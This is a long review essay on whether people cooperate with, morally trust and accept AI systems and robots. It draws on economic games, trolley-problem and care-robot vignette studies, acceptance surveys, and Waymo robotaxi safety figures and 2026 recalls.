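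Cooperation peaked when agents broke a few promises, but those agents also had a different personality and sent different messages. Any of these three differences could have made people cooperate more, so the result doesn't establish that designers should make machines break promises now and then.

The effect of disclosing that a partner is a machine is less settled. Disclosure removed the bots' advantage in the 2019 study but helped them in the partner-selection game once players had gained some experience. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment without saying which partners were machines, their main results stayed the same. Players may have guessed this from the messages. Or they may have treated the cooperative agents badly because the agents were easy targets, and would have done the same to a person who always cooperated.

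### When a machine is one of a group

In groups, people may cooperate just as much when they are told a partner is an AI as when they are told it is human. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and the computer multiplied the common pot by 1.5 before sharing it out. The researchers told some groups that the bot was human and others that it was an AI. Some bots always gave everything, some gave nothing, and some matched the group's previous average contribution.

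Average contributions under the two labels differed by only 0.4 tokens, although the researchers had predicted that people would give less when they knew about an AI. An unplanned further test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens. People gave more if the rest of the group had given more in the previous round, and this response was about equally strong under both labels.

Mutzner and colleagues showed players only the group's total, so nobody could tell what the fourth player had done. That may explain the result. Replacing a bot that gave everything with one that gave nothing cost each player 37.5 tokens a round, but it had no detectable effect on what people gave. If people didn't respond to that, they were unlikely to respond to a label.

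Having a human majority may also matter. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and others (2025) in which participants who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less than those with human partners. Cooperation rose when players could punish one another, but the gap closed only when they could also reward one another. Working with one AI colleague among several people is therefore different from being surrounded by machines, and most workplaces today resemble only the first case.

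### Drivers with an assistant

Machines can also change how people cooperate with each other, even when the machines aren't partners themselves. Shirado and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people drive robotic vehicles by remote control in a task that required them to coordinate repeatedly. They varied whether the vehicles helped with braking or steering and whether the drivers could communicate. They tracked how often drivers made concessions from one round to the next, including after they switched the assistance off. According to Yasseri and colleagues, this revealed effects on reciprocity between the drivers that measuring only immediate performance would have missed.

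Giving way is a small favor, and people return favors only if they recognize them. When a car brakes by itself, the other driver may not know whether anyone chose to let her through. An engineer who tested such a car only for collisions and delays could rate it excellent and miss a change in how people treat one another. The norm view requires a robot to follow social norms, but it should also cover machines that weaken those norms among people.

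Fully driverless cars face the machine penalty more directly. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human drivers were less likely to give way at junctions to autonomous vehicles than to other human drivers. People treated Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents similarly. A driver who is sure a robotaxi will brake can push in front of it at little risk to herself.

### Trust or a good prediction?

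That driver relies completely on the robotaxi's good behavior and exploits it. People may therefore expect a partner to behave well and still not cooperate, and they can also cooperate without trusting the partner.

In the British game, a player who cares only about her own points can decide whether to cooperate by predicting the AI's moves. Suppose she expects it to copy her last move. Over an average game of five rounds, steady cooperation earns her 5 × 30 = 150 points. Constant defection earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four, for a total of 105, so she should cooperate. If she expected the AI never to retaliate, constant defection would earn 5 × 37 = 185, and she should defect.

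GPT-5.2 mostly copied its partner's last move, and when it announced a strategy in chat, it nearly always said it would answer defection with defection. A selfish player could learn from one conversation that defecting wouldn't benefit them, which would explain why the first chat had a large effect and later ones had almost none. People who couldn't chat seem to have learned this more slowly, since both sides cooperated in 34 percent of rounds in their first three games and 52 percent in their last three.

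Anwar and Georgalos do report one sign of warmth toward AI partners. When people could chat before every round, about 40 percent of those with an AI partner seemed to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15 percent of those with a human partner. People with human partners more often played tit-for-tat. But these strategies look different only after somebody has defected, which was the case in fewer than one in six rounds with the AI. Many of the apparently unconditional cooperators may never have had a reason to retaliate.

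Whether a successful prediction counts as trust depends partly on the definition of trust. Rousseau and colleagues would count it as trust, while Mark Ryan would call it reliance. The games can show whether a machine's perceived character affects how people treat it, but they can't settle that dispute.

The findings are mixed. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment rated both the fair and the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than human partners, yet cooperated less with the cooperative agents. People cooperated more with human partners they found more trustworthy, but cooperation with machines was associated instead with how intelligent and fair the agent seemed. In the public goods game, however, people who said they trusted the AI contributed more, though they reported this trust only after playing.

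Older brain research also suggests that people think differently about machine partners than about human ones. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019) reviews studies in which a brain region involved in working out what others believe and want was active when people played against humans, but not when they played against machines. In one study, the machine followed a fixed rule that players knew, so there were no beliefs or wishes to work out. People may respond differently to a machine that argues for its plan in fluent English.

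These results are consistent with Kuipers's claim that cooperation needs trust, since he doesn't claim that trust guarantees cooperation. But they do show that people won't always cooperate with a trustworthy machine. Kuipers describes a player who gets a bonus for cooperating and cooperates with everybody. The cooperative agents behaved much like this player, and people took advantage of them. Machines that follow norms will do well among people only if those people feel bound by norms toward the machines, or if the machines can respond to bad treatment.

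### Pennies and volunteers

All these players had very little money at stake. An American playing second could gain about 60 cents by exploiting a machine. In the British experiment, defecting against a cooperator earned an extra 56 pence, and only if the computer later picked that game for payment. Putting all 100 tokens into the common pot for one round of the public goods game cost a player about 4 pence. People may be kind to a machine when it costs them this little and stop when it costs more. They may also exploit one for fun because nobody gets hurt.

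Money is an odd stake for a machine, and *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) addresses the objection that bots don't care about it. Its participants didn't think that bots wanted money, but did think that they were programmed to behave as if they wanted it. This helps to justify using money in the games. But with a care robot or a self-driving car, people fear injury and humiliation, which the machine doesn't share.

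The samples are also narrow. Online volunteers and students can read a payoff table and are used to screens. Of the 1,163 people who opened the Japanese experiment, 217 failed the comprehension tests and 346 left before finishing or never got a partner. Jiang and Yang's 30 participants were all under 30, and 23 of them used AI almost every day. These studies probably included no one in their eighties who needs help getting out of bed.

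Online players also cannot see who is on the other side, so they may suspect that a supposed human is a bot. That suspicion makes the two conditions more alike and a real penalty harder to detect. In the public goods game, 19 percent of players doubted the researchers' description of the group. Excluding them didn't change the conclusion, but the smaller sample made the estimate less precise.

The main limitation of these games is that the machine can only share points or keep them, and sometimes keep or break a promise about which it will do. Players never learn whether it would reveal a secret, admit a mistake or treat a third person unfairly, and such behavior is a large part of what people mean when they call someone trustworthy.

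## Does moral conduct make people trust a machine more?

Kuipers also claims that moral conduct earns trust. Psychologists mostly test this by describing a machine that faces a moral choice and asking people to judge it. Participants might read about a runaway train in a mine, or a patient who refuses her medicine.

The answers can support three different conclusions: that people approve of what the machine did, that they trust the machine, or that they act on that trust, for example by following its advice. Lee and See's operators could trust a machine without relying on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also describes the reverse, in which people call an AI system untrustworthy but still change their minds when it advises them to.

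### Scoring moral trust

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust is a questionnaire that scores moral trust and performance trust separately. Its 16 items, each rated from 0 to 7, fall into four groups that cover whether an agent is ethical, sincere, reliable and capable. Researchers average the ethical and sincere items to score moral trust, and the reliable and capable items to score performance trust, also called "capacity trust." A high moral trust score means that the person treats the machine as something that could be honest or do wrong, not that the machine has morals.

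Many other questionnaires mix the two kinds of trust. One popular scale for trust in automation counts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" toward the same total, so a higher score could reflect either.

Moral conduct does seem to make people trust a machine more. In research that Everett and colleagues review, people rated an AI system as more trustworthy when either its performance or its morality improved. Which matters more depends on the machine. One preprint they cite compared 20 AI systems and found that performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps, while morality was the stronger one for autonomous killer drones. This roughly fits the idea that people worry about a machine's morals when it could hurt someone. But these are ratings, and people who like a machine may rate everything about it highly.

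### Blaming a robot that does nothing

The best-known experiments adapt the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In 2015 Malle and colleagues gave participants a version with either a human repairman or a robot in this position. Participants blamed the human more than the robot for diverting the train, and the robot more than the human for letting it run on. They also expected the robot, more than the human, to divert the train.

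Later experiments, including one in Japan, also found that people blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing, although they often blamed the two about equally for diverting the train. A robot's appearance also affected blame. When Malle and colleagues showed participants pictures, mechanical-looking robots received more blame for doing nothing than for acting, while humanoid robots, AI systems without a body, and humans received more blame for acting.

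These results complicate the advice that robots should follow society's norms. A robot that did what people would want from a human in its place could still disappoint them, and changing its appearance might change what they want. But the experiments measured blame, which differs from trust. For example, a passenger may blame a bus driver for one bad decision and still get on the same bus the next day.

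Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, measured both blame and trust. In their story, a repairman in a coal mine has to decide whether to divert a train, which would kill one miner and save four. He asks his assistant, either a human or a robot, who advises him to divert the train or to leave it alone. Participants then rated the assistant's blame from 0 to 10 and filled out the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust.

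| Rating | Human adviser | Robot adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust, both kinds of advice | 4.55 | 3.66 |
| Capacity trust, advised diverting | 4.66 | 5.15 |
| Capacity trust, advised against diverting | 4.19 | 3.86 |
| Blame, advised diverting | 3.30 | 4.16 |
| Blame, advised against diverting | 3.39 | 5.26 |

Starr and colleagues scored moral trust and trust in competence separately. Participants trusted the robot clearly less than humans on moral grounds but, overall, no less on competence. A single trust score would have hidden this difference and shown only a 0.4-point gap in favor of humans, on evidence slightly weaker than the researchers' own standard required.

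Advisers who recommended diverting the train scored 0.6 points higher on moral trust and 0.9 points higher on capacity trust than those who recommended against it, although the story gave no other information about their competence. People apparently infer competence from a moral choice. So a moral choice can affect both kinds of trust even when a questionnaire measures them separately.

The figures for blame need more caution. Of the 370 people assigned to a robot adviser, Starr and colleagues excluded the 38.9 percent who said that a robot is not a proper target of blame. After further exclusions, about 300 of the original 555 participants remained. Removing people who refuse to blame robots must raise the average blame that robots receive. That may help explain why *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes the opposite pattern in other research, where people judged humans more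 blameworthy than AI for the same harmful act. The exclusions are also informative, since more than a third of those who read about a robot adviser took the reliance view, at least about blame.

### The same advice from a machine

Bigman and Gray (2018) reported that many people would prefer machines to make no moral decisions at all. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) cite this work as evidence that people distrust AI on moral questions because they think it has no inner experience. People may think a machine that has never felt pain or fear is a poor judge of who should be hurt or frightened.

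Myers and Everett tested whether this distrust persists when a machine gives the same advice as a person. In their first experiment, 1,008 British participants each read two dilemmas, gave an opinion on what to do, and then read the recommendation of a human or AI adviser. Some dilemmas involved killing someone as a means of saving others, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. In others the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one. The advisers appealed either to the greater good or to the duty not to kill, in the same wording whether they were human or AI.

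Participants trusted the AI advisers less, were less willing to trust them on other issues, and put more blame on anyone who followed their advice. A second experiment with 1,030 people gave the same result. Its effect on trust was 0.29 in standardized units, about what the researchers call small to medium.

Trust also depended on the kind of advice. When the death was a side effect, participants tended to trust utilitarian advisers more than advisers who refused to kill, which fits the result from the coal mine. They trusted utilitarian advisers less when killing was the means of saving others. Agreement explains some of this, because people trust those who agree with them, and 70 percent of participants favored the sacrifice in the first kind of case but only 42 percent in the second. Once Myers and Everett allowed for agreement, participants placed more trust in the advisers who refused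 to kill in both kinds of case.

The second experiment added milder dilemmas. In one, an engineer has to choose between spending a week building houses for charity and spending it with her lonely mother, who is housebound after an operation. Only 22 percent of participants preferred the utilitarian answer in such cases, and they trusted advisers who gave it less. But here the difference in trust was fully explained by whether participants agreed with the adviser. Beyond the effect of ordinary disagreement, an adviser's willingness to harm someone seems to reduce trust more than a concern for the greater good does.

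Research on human advisers suggests that predictability is part of the reason. Myers and Everett cite a study in which people found utilitarians less predictable and less moral than those who followed rules, until the researchers made the utilitarians seem more predictable. People who know that a friend will never kill don't have to wonder whether that friend might kill them to save more people.

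Participants expected AI to be utilitarian and were more surprised when it wasn't. In the second experiment, recommending a killing reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers, probably because people had expected better of the humans. The first experiment found no such difference, so this result is less certain than the others.

The results partly support Kuipers. An adviser's moral position does affect how much people trust it, even when they agree with it. But conduct can't be all that matters, since people trusted a machine less than a human who said the same thing. Kuipers might reply that people judge one another by reputation and repeated observation, and that a single recommendation is a very short record. Myers and Everett found some evidence for this. The more participants agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser in future. With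 AI advisers, more agreement went with a lower expectation of future agreement, so participants seem to have treated good advice from a machine as a fluke.

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A human adviser's principles may also change, but usually not overnight and in every conversation at once. People who trust a chatbot's moral judgment are trusting a particular version, which the company can replace without asking them.

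It is also unclear whether the right moral style would overcome the suspicion. PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which a chatbot answered dilemmas, some life-and-death and others less severe, with either a trade-off or a refusal to cause harm. According to the article, the data suggested that no single conversational cue guarantees trust.

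### A robot nurse and a refusal

*Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023) asked 524 people, mostly in Brazil and Portugal, about the problem that the two designers of the care robot disagreed about. Lena, a human nurse or a nursing robot in 2035, looks after a physically ill woman with no mental impairment. The woman refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains how taking it would help her or how not taking it would harm her, then either accepts the refusal or says that the woman must take the medicine. The averages below, on a scale from 1 to 7, combine the ratings for the human and the robot.

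| Rating | Lena accepts the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants thought accepting the refusal was morally better and much warmer, but they found Lena slightly more trustworthy when she insisted. A researcher who asked only which choice people preferred would have predicted the wrong effect on trust.

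The difference in trustworthiness is only a quarter of a point, and part of it may come from how trustworthiness was measured. Soares and colleagues used the words "reliable", "sincere" and "honest". A nurse who makes sure that her patient takes every dose is reliable in one sense, but none of these words measures whether the patient would confide in her afterwards.

The scenario also involves a conflict between two norms, respect for a patient's wishes and care for her health, and Lena follows one of them whatever she does. The experiment therefore doesn't show that moral conduct lowers trust. It does show that "follow moral norms" is incomplete advice for a designer who wants people to trust a machine, because the norm they most approve of may not be the one that earns their trust.

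Whether Lena was a robot made no difference to how acceptable or trustworthy participants found her, but they held the human more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30). Earlier experiments by Laakasuo and others used a harsher version, in which the nurse had orders to medicate the patient by force. Participants in those experiments found humans more trustworthy than robots and judged a robot that used force more harshly than a human who did. Whether the nurse obeyed or refused the orders didn't affect how trustworthy they found the nurse. So respecting the patient's wishes didn't make people trust the nurse more in either set of experiments.

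Short written scenarios like these, called vignettes, are a good way to find out which choices people approve of. Researchers can change one detail and keep everything else the same, and nobody gets hurt. Vignettes are a weaker guide to trust, because someone reading about Lena isn't vulnerable to her. Only 11.5 percent of the participants said they had ever needed care. Their ratings measure how trustworthy a nurse looks to an observer, which may be quite different from how she looks to her patient.

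Vignette studies that end with a rating don't directly measure whether people act on their trust. There is some evidence that they do when the one being judged is human. Myers and Everett describe experiments in which people read about someone who would or wouldn't push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Participants rated the person who refused as more trustworthy and trusted that person with more money in a trust game. For machines, the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people receive moral advice and can change their minds.

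### Following advice they say they distrust

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) gave participants advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. The advice shifted their judgments even when it came without an argument.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covers 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to move their own judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when that advice appealed to duties.

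These participants had only just met their adviser, whereas the 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) worked with theirs for three months. Of these cadets, 41 worked with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human assistant who gave the same support in simulated command exercises. They then faced an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from saving all the civilians but none of the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to saving all the soldiers but none of the civilians, with about 4 million. The other three options were compromises.

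Each cadet chose an option alone, read the assistant's recommendation to minimize total deaths, and chose again. The assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths, and the cadet chose a third time. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant (49 percent) and 10 of the 21 with a human assistant (48 percent) changed their choice. After the second, 28 of these 30 cadets changed again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

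In their written explanations, several cadets doubted that the robot had any moral authority. One wrote that it was "a computer program and does not know moral correctness" and that it saw only the end goal. Another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A third found it useful for intelligence but didn't particularly trust its advice. Cadets rejected human advice too, and one called his adviser an idiot, but nobody claimed that the human was incapable of moral reasoning.

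The cadets' doubts resemble Mark Ryan's argument and the result from the coal mine, where participants trusted the robot's competence but not its morals. Yet the robot swayed cadets about as often as the human did. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points, so it can't establish that the two had equal influence. Still, it provides no evidence that the cadets' doubts made them less likely to be swayed by the robot.

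Cadets who changed their minds did not necessarily trust the robot. Everett and colleagues note that some researchers treat following a recommendation as trusting behavior, while others call it persuasion. If a cadet switches because he reads in the recommendation that one option would kill two million fewer people, he has accepted a reason he could also have found in a book. He makes himself vulnerable to the robot only if he switches because the robot said so. Most explanations gave reasons for the choice. Fewer than 8 percent of responses described anything like following orders, and cadets with a robot adviser often cited the number of deaths.

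The ChatGPT experiment is harder to explain this way because advice without an argument also worked. But even a bare recommendation may prompt people to think of a reason for it, and people don't always know why they changed their minds. The cadet study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because being asked again made them think they should. Every cadet heard the utilitarian recommendation first, and the second recommendation was closer to what most of them had wanted at the start, which would make it easy to follow no matter who gave it.

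Advice experiments come closer to measuring action than ratings do, but they don't test real dependence on a machine. The cadets changed an answer on a form, with no lives at stake. Still, the experiments show that people who say they distrust a machine's morals may be open to its influence, so their skepticism may not protect them from bad moral advice.

### Whose morals?

A company might try to earn trust by giving each customer a machine that shares the customer's principles. *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching* (Chen, Zu and Song, 2023) tested this idea for self-driving cars with 200 people in China, selected for their strongly utilitarian or strongly duty-based views. Each watched a video of a car that either hit one person to spare five or stayed on its route and hit the five. Participants then rated their trust in autonomous vehicles from 1 to 5.

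| Participants | Car hits one to spare five | Car stays on its route and hits five |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3.36 | 3.80 |
| Duty-based | 3.08 | 2.99 |

People did not trust a car more when it acted on their own moral principle. Utilitarians reported the most trust after watching the car that broke their principle, and for the other participants the car's choice made little difference. Chen and colleagues attribute this to selfishness, since utilitarians might like to live among machines that follow strict rules. But in the videos the car chose between one stranger and five, and the person inside it had nothing at stake.

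The study has more basic problems. It gives two different sets of group sizes, and one passage claims that trust was highest when the person and the car were both utilitarian, which the averages contradict. To confirm that participants were utilitarian, the researchers asked whether they would secretly report a friend's mistake to beat him in an election at work, but someone who says yes may just be ambitious. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against matching, and it provides no evidence for it.

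Other research shows the influence of selfishness more clearly. According to Everett and colleagues, people trust self-driving cars more when the cars protect their passengers rather than pedestrians. People are also less likely to see an AI system's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. People asked to report the result of a dice roll were more likely to cheat if they could hand the decision to an opaque algorithm.

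In such cases a machine gains its user's trust by treating other people worse. Kuipers's argument is about trust throughout a society, so he can fairly reply that the pedestrian's trust counts as much as the passenger's. But the passenger pays for the ride, and a company that measures trust only among its customers could make its cars less considerate and see its trust scores improve.

### When a machine breaks a norm

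Bad conduct does make people trust a machine less. Tossell and colleagues cite experiments in which robots that cheated or behaved rudely made people uncomfortable and less willing to rely on them. Mistakes of competence also reduce trust. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly when an algorithm gets something wrong, especially on a task people consider easy. People also lose confidence in a statistical model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

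These separate findings do not show whether moral failures or failures of competence damage trust more, because cheating in a game and a bad forecast differ in how much harm they do and to whom. A fair comparison would keep the harm the same and change only the reason for it. Suppose a care robot tells a resident's daughter something the resident said in confidence. The robot may have mistaken the daughter for a nurse, which is a failure of competence, or its maker may have set it to tell relatives whatever they want to know, which is a moral failure even if the robot has no motives of its own.

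The resident's reasons for trusting the robot again would differ in the two cases. If the robot had confused two faces, an apology and proof of better face recognition would address the problem. If it had followed its settings, an apology would mean little unless the maker changed those settings. An honest explanation would help her in both cases, but in the second it should lower her trust, because she would learn that the robot had never been set up to serve her interests. A denial might preserve her trust for a while by leaving her with a false belief about who hears what she says.

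A designer who measures success by how quickly trust recovers would have reason to choose whichever response restored it fastest, even the denial. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which rules out choosing a response on that basis.

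## Does trust decide whether people accept robots and AI in use?

A company that tries to restore its customers' trust in a robot presumably expects them to keep using it. Kuipers similarly assumes that a society will accept robots only if it can trust them. Laboratory experiments are a poor test of this because participants have already agreed to deal with the machine. Surveys that ask people whether they would use a robot provide better evidence, as do machines that the public can already use or refuse.

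### How acceptance surveys work

Many of these surveys build on the Technology Acceptance Model. In the model, as Inie (2024) describes it in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, how useful and easy to use a system seems determines a person's attitude toward using it, which determines whether they intend to use it and so whether they do. Robot researchers have added other variables, including trust and anxiety.

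They measure each variable by asking people how much they agree with a few statements. A statistical program then estimates a path from each score to the intention to use the robot. A path of 0.4 from trust to intention means that if two people match on every other score in the model, but one is a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) higher on trust, the model predicts that her intention will be 0.4 standard deviations higher.

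Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer (2022), in *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention*, used this method with 341 people. Each watched a one-minute video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, approaching a table at a Swiss business school and talking with the people there. The participants then rated statements about service robots from 1 to 7.

| Score | Average rating | Path to intention |
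|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | 4.43 | 0.380 |
| Social cues (acting like a human) | 3.90 | 0.325 |
| Threat to privacy | 5.09 | −0.178 |
| Responsibility | 4.62 | 0.079 |
| Autonomy | 3.46 | No clear effect |
| Threat to jobs | 5.25 | No clear effect |

Together the six scores accounted for 50.7 percent of the variation in intention, and trust had the strongest path. The statements about trust were about whether robots are safe, whether hackers could attack them and whether their errors might hurt someone. None were about whether a robot would be honest or fair. The study therefore links intention to something close to performance trust, but it did not test moral trust, so it doesn't clearly support Kuipers. Respondents also never saw Pepper decide anything, because a person was controlling it from a tablet.

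Respondents worried about unemployment more than anything else, but those who worried more about it were no less willing to use a robot. What people tell pollsters they dislike about a technology may therefore have little to do with whether they would use it.

### Intention, use and causes

The researchers assumed that trust leads to the intention to use a robot. Respondents answered all the questions at one sitting, and the correlation of 0.57 between their trust and intention scores would be the same if intention led to trust. Someone who already wants to try a robot may decide that it must be safe, and someone who loves gadgets may give high ratings to both. To test the direction, researchers would have to change people's trust, for example by showing half of them a video in which Pepper tells a stranger a guest's room number, and then see whether fewer people in that half wanted to use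 the robot than in the other half.

Intending to use a robot is also different from using one. Two of the four statements used to measure intention were about being impressed by service robots and being willing to recommend them. People could agree with these without buying a robot or talking to one in front of colleagues. Etemad-Sajadi and colleagues themselves warn that the "wow" effect of a first encounter may wear off.

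A newer survey suggests that people can see a use for a robot without trusting it. Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026), in *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, analyzed answers from 217 adults, mostly in the Lisbon area, on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 3.59 that a robot could help with many things and 3.31 that using one is a good idea, but only 2.55 for "I would trust a robot's advice." Respondents liked the idea of a robot that cleans or shops much more than one that helps them bathe or dress. They also generally disagreed with letting a robot manage their medication, although the paper's abstract lists this among the tasks they accepted more readily.

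The paper, citing other research, calls trust one of the strongest predictors of willingness to use care robots. Its own analysis compares the average answers of different generations and doesn't estimate the effect of trust on intention to use the robots. The generations did not differ detectably in whether they would trust a robot's advice, but they did differ in how scary they found robots. The youngest group, aged 18 to 29, averaged 3.51 on this question, compared with 2.27 among people over 61, and was also less willing to accept help with intimate care. Most of the youngest group were university students imagining a distant old age, so their fear may be a poor guide to what they will accept when they need help.

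### Robotaxis in use

Driverless taxis are a better test, because people have to get in and pay. Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week by November 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites data from California's utilities regulator showing a record 1,528,823 Waymo rides in the state in September, after a slow summer.

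Waymo also publishes its own safety figures, which El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) summarizes. In 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, the cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 such crashes over the whole distance, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

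These figures come from the operator itself, and the result depends on which human driving it compares its cars with. But the gap is too large for a modest error in the comparison to close. A more basic limit is that the figures count only injuries. Most parents would call it a serious wrong for a car to drive past a school bus while children are getting off, but the figures don't include it unless the car hits a child.

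Public opinion of self-driving cars is much less favorable than their safety figures. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, and Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports how comfortable people in each country would feel riding in one. The table combines "very" and "fairly" comfortable into one figure, and does the same for uncomfortable.

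| Country | Comfortable | Uncomfortable | Very uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% | 14% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| US | 31% | 63% | 42% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% | 32% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% | 32% |
| France | 26% | 64% | 34% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% | 37% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% | 47% |

Waymo built its service in the United States, yet a larger share of people there would be very uncomfortable than in any other country except Britain. The wording of a question also matters, because people can be open to trying something that makes them uncomfortable. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 55 percent of Americans in a survey by the car-industry firm Cox Automotive said they were open to using robotaxis.

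### What opinion follows

Public opinion of driverless cars does not match their safety record, which suggests that they make streets safer. HeadTopics' *Poll* reports a survey by the firm Liaison Strategies in Toronto, where Waymo began mapping streets in October 2026 and plans to open a full service in 2028. About 45 percent of respondents thought driverless cars would make streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, and 19 percent thought they would make them safer.

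Some of these people may not know Waymo's figures, and others may not believe them, but they may also have a good reason to discount them. The figures come from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, and 24 percent of the Toronto respondents worried most about how the cars would handle a Canadian winter. Lee and See would call that specificity, since a record on dry roads in Phoenix is weak evidence of how the cars would drive on ice.

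Respondents to the Toronto survey also chose between two rides. When both cost $20 and arrived at the same time, 71 percent chose a car with a driver and 15 percent chose Waymo. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, its share rose to 27 percent. The choice was hypothetical, but the change suggests that a discount as small as $5 can overcome some people's reluctance, even when the car is no more trustworthy.

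Direct experience seems to matter more than statistics. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83 percent of people in the Cox survey who had ridden in a robotaxi said the experience improved their view of autonomous vehicles. Among those who had not ridden in one, 61 percent were uncomfortable with a car without a human driver.

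The comparison exaggerates the effect of riding, because people who are afraid of driverless cars don't hail them. The 83 percent figure is better evidence because it measures change within each rider, though it relies on riders' memories of what they thought before. Only 18 percent of Americans have used a robotaxi, so riding has improved the opinion of only about 15 percent of the public. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5 percent of 1,280 residents had used the service recently, and most were skeptical of its safety.

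People may come to trust a machine by using it, although the usual account puts trust first. Many robotaxi riders may have tried one out of curiosity, or because it was the nearest car, and come to trust it afterwards. A survey taken after the ride would find that riders trust robotaxis more than other people do, and an acceptance model would treat that trust as the cause of their use.

Cox also found that 64 percent of people who had never ridden would want the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. It already is, according to Waymo's figures. So these people either don't accept the figures or mean more by "safer" than a lower injury rate, such as knowing that the car will behave sensibly when something odd happens.

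A Cox researcher told Scripps News that high-profile incidents had slowed acceptance. This is plausible, but the survey figures don't separate the effect of single incidents from other influences. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that during 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo declined while more of them considered using it. Waymo had several months of bad press that year and also expanded into new cities, so each change has more than one possible explanation. The changes may also have happened in different people, with some getting a useful new service while others only read about its failures.

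Still, the result doesn't fit a simple chain in which a better attitude leads to more use. It makes more sense if acceptance involves more than one group. Riders decide whether the car is worth the fare, while pedestrians have no such choice and can influence its use only through politics or the regulator. Growing ridership shows that enough customers accept the cars, but it doesn't show that society as a whole does.

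### One car's mistake and the whole fleet

Incidents matter more for robotaxis than for human drivers because the cars share software. When one person drives into floodwater, we learn mainly about that person. Kuipers's point that one car's behavior is evidence about all the others applies to failures as much as to good conduct.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a fleet's software has a flaw in how it handles flooded roads. If it has the flaw, a car drives into the water on one encounter in ten, and if it doesn't, no car ever does. One car driving into the water raises the probability of a flaw from 10 percent to 100 percent for the entire fleet. One car stopping lowers it only to about 9 percent, and it takes 23 stops in a row to bring it below 1 percent. Under these assumptions, distrust should spread faster than trust, and people who lose confidence in an algorithm after one bad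 mistake are not necessarily unreasonable.

Something similar happened in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded lane on a road with a 40-mph limit. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* explains that the software recognized the hazard and slowed the car but still let it drive into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that regulators estimated the defect rate at 100 percent. Every car ran the defective software, though almost none had encountered a flood. Two more rounds of recalls followed that year.

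| Recall in 2026 | What the cars had done | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Entered a flooded lane | 3,791 |
| June | Drove onto closed freeways, 13 times | 3,871 |
| November | Entered closed freeway lanes; failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 |

The June figures come from Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, which places six of the incidents in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The November figure comes from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and covers all of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

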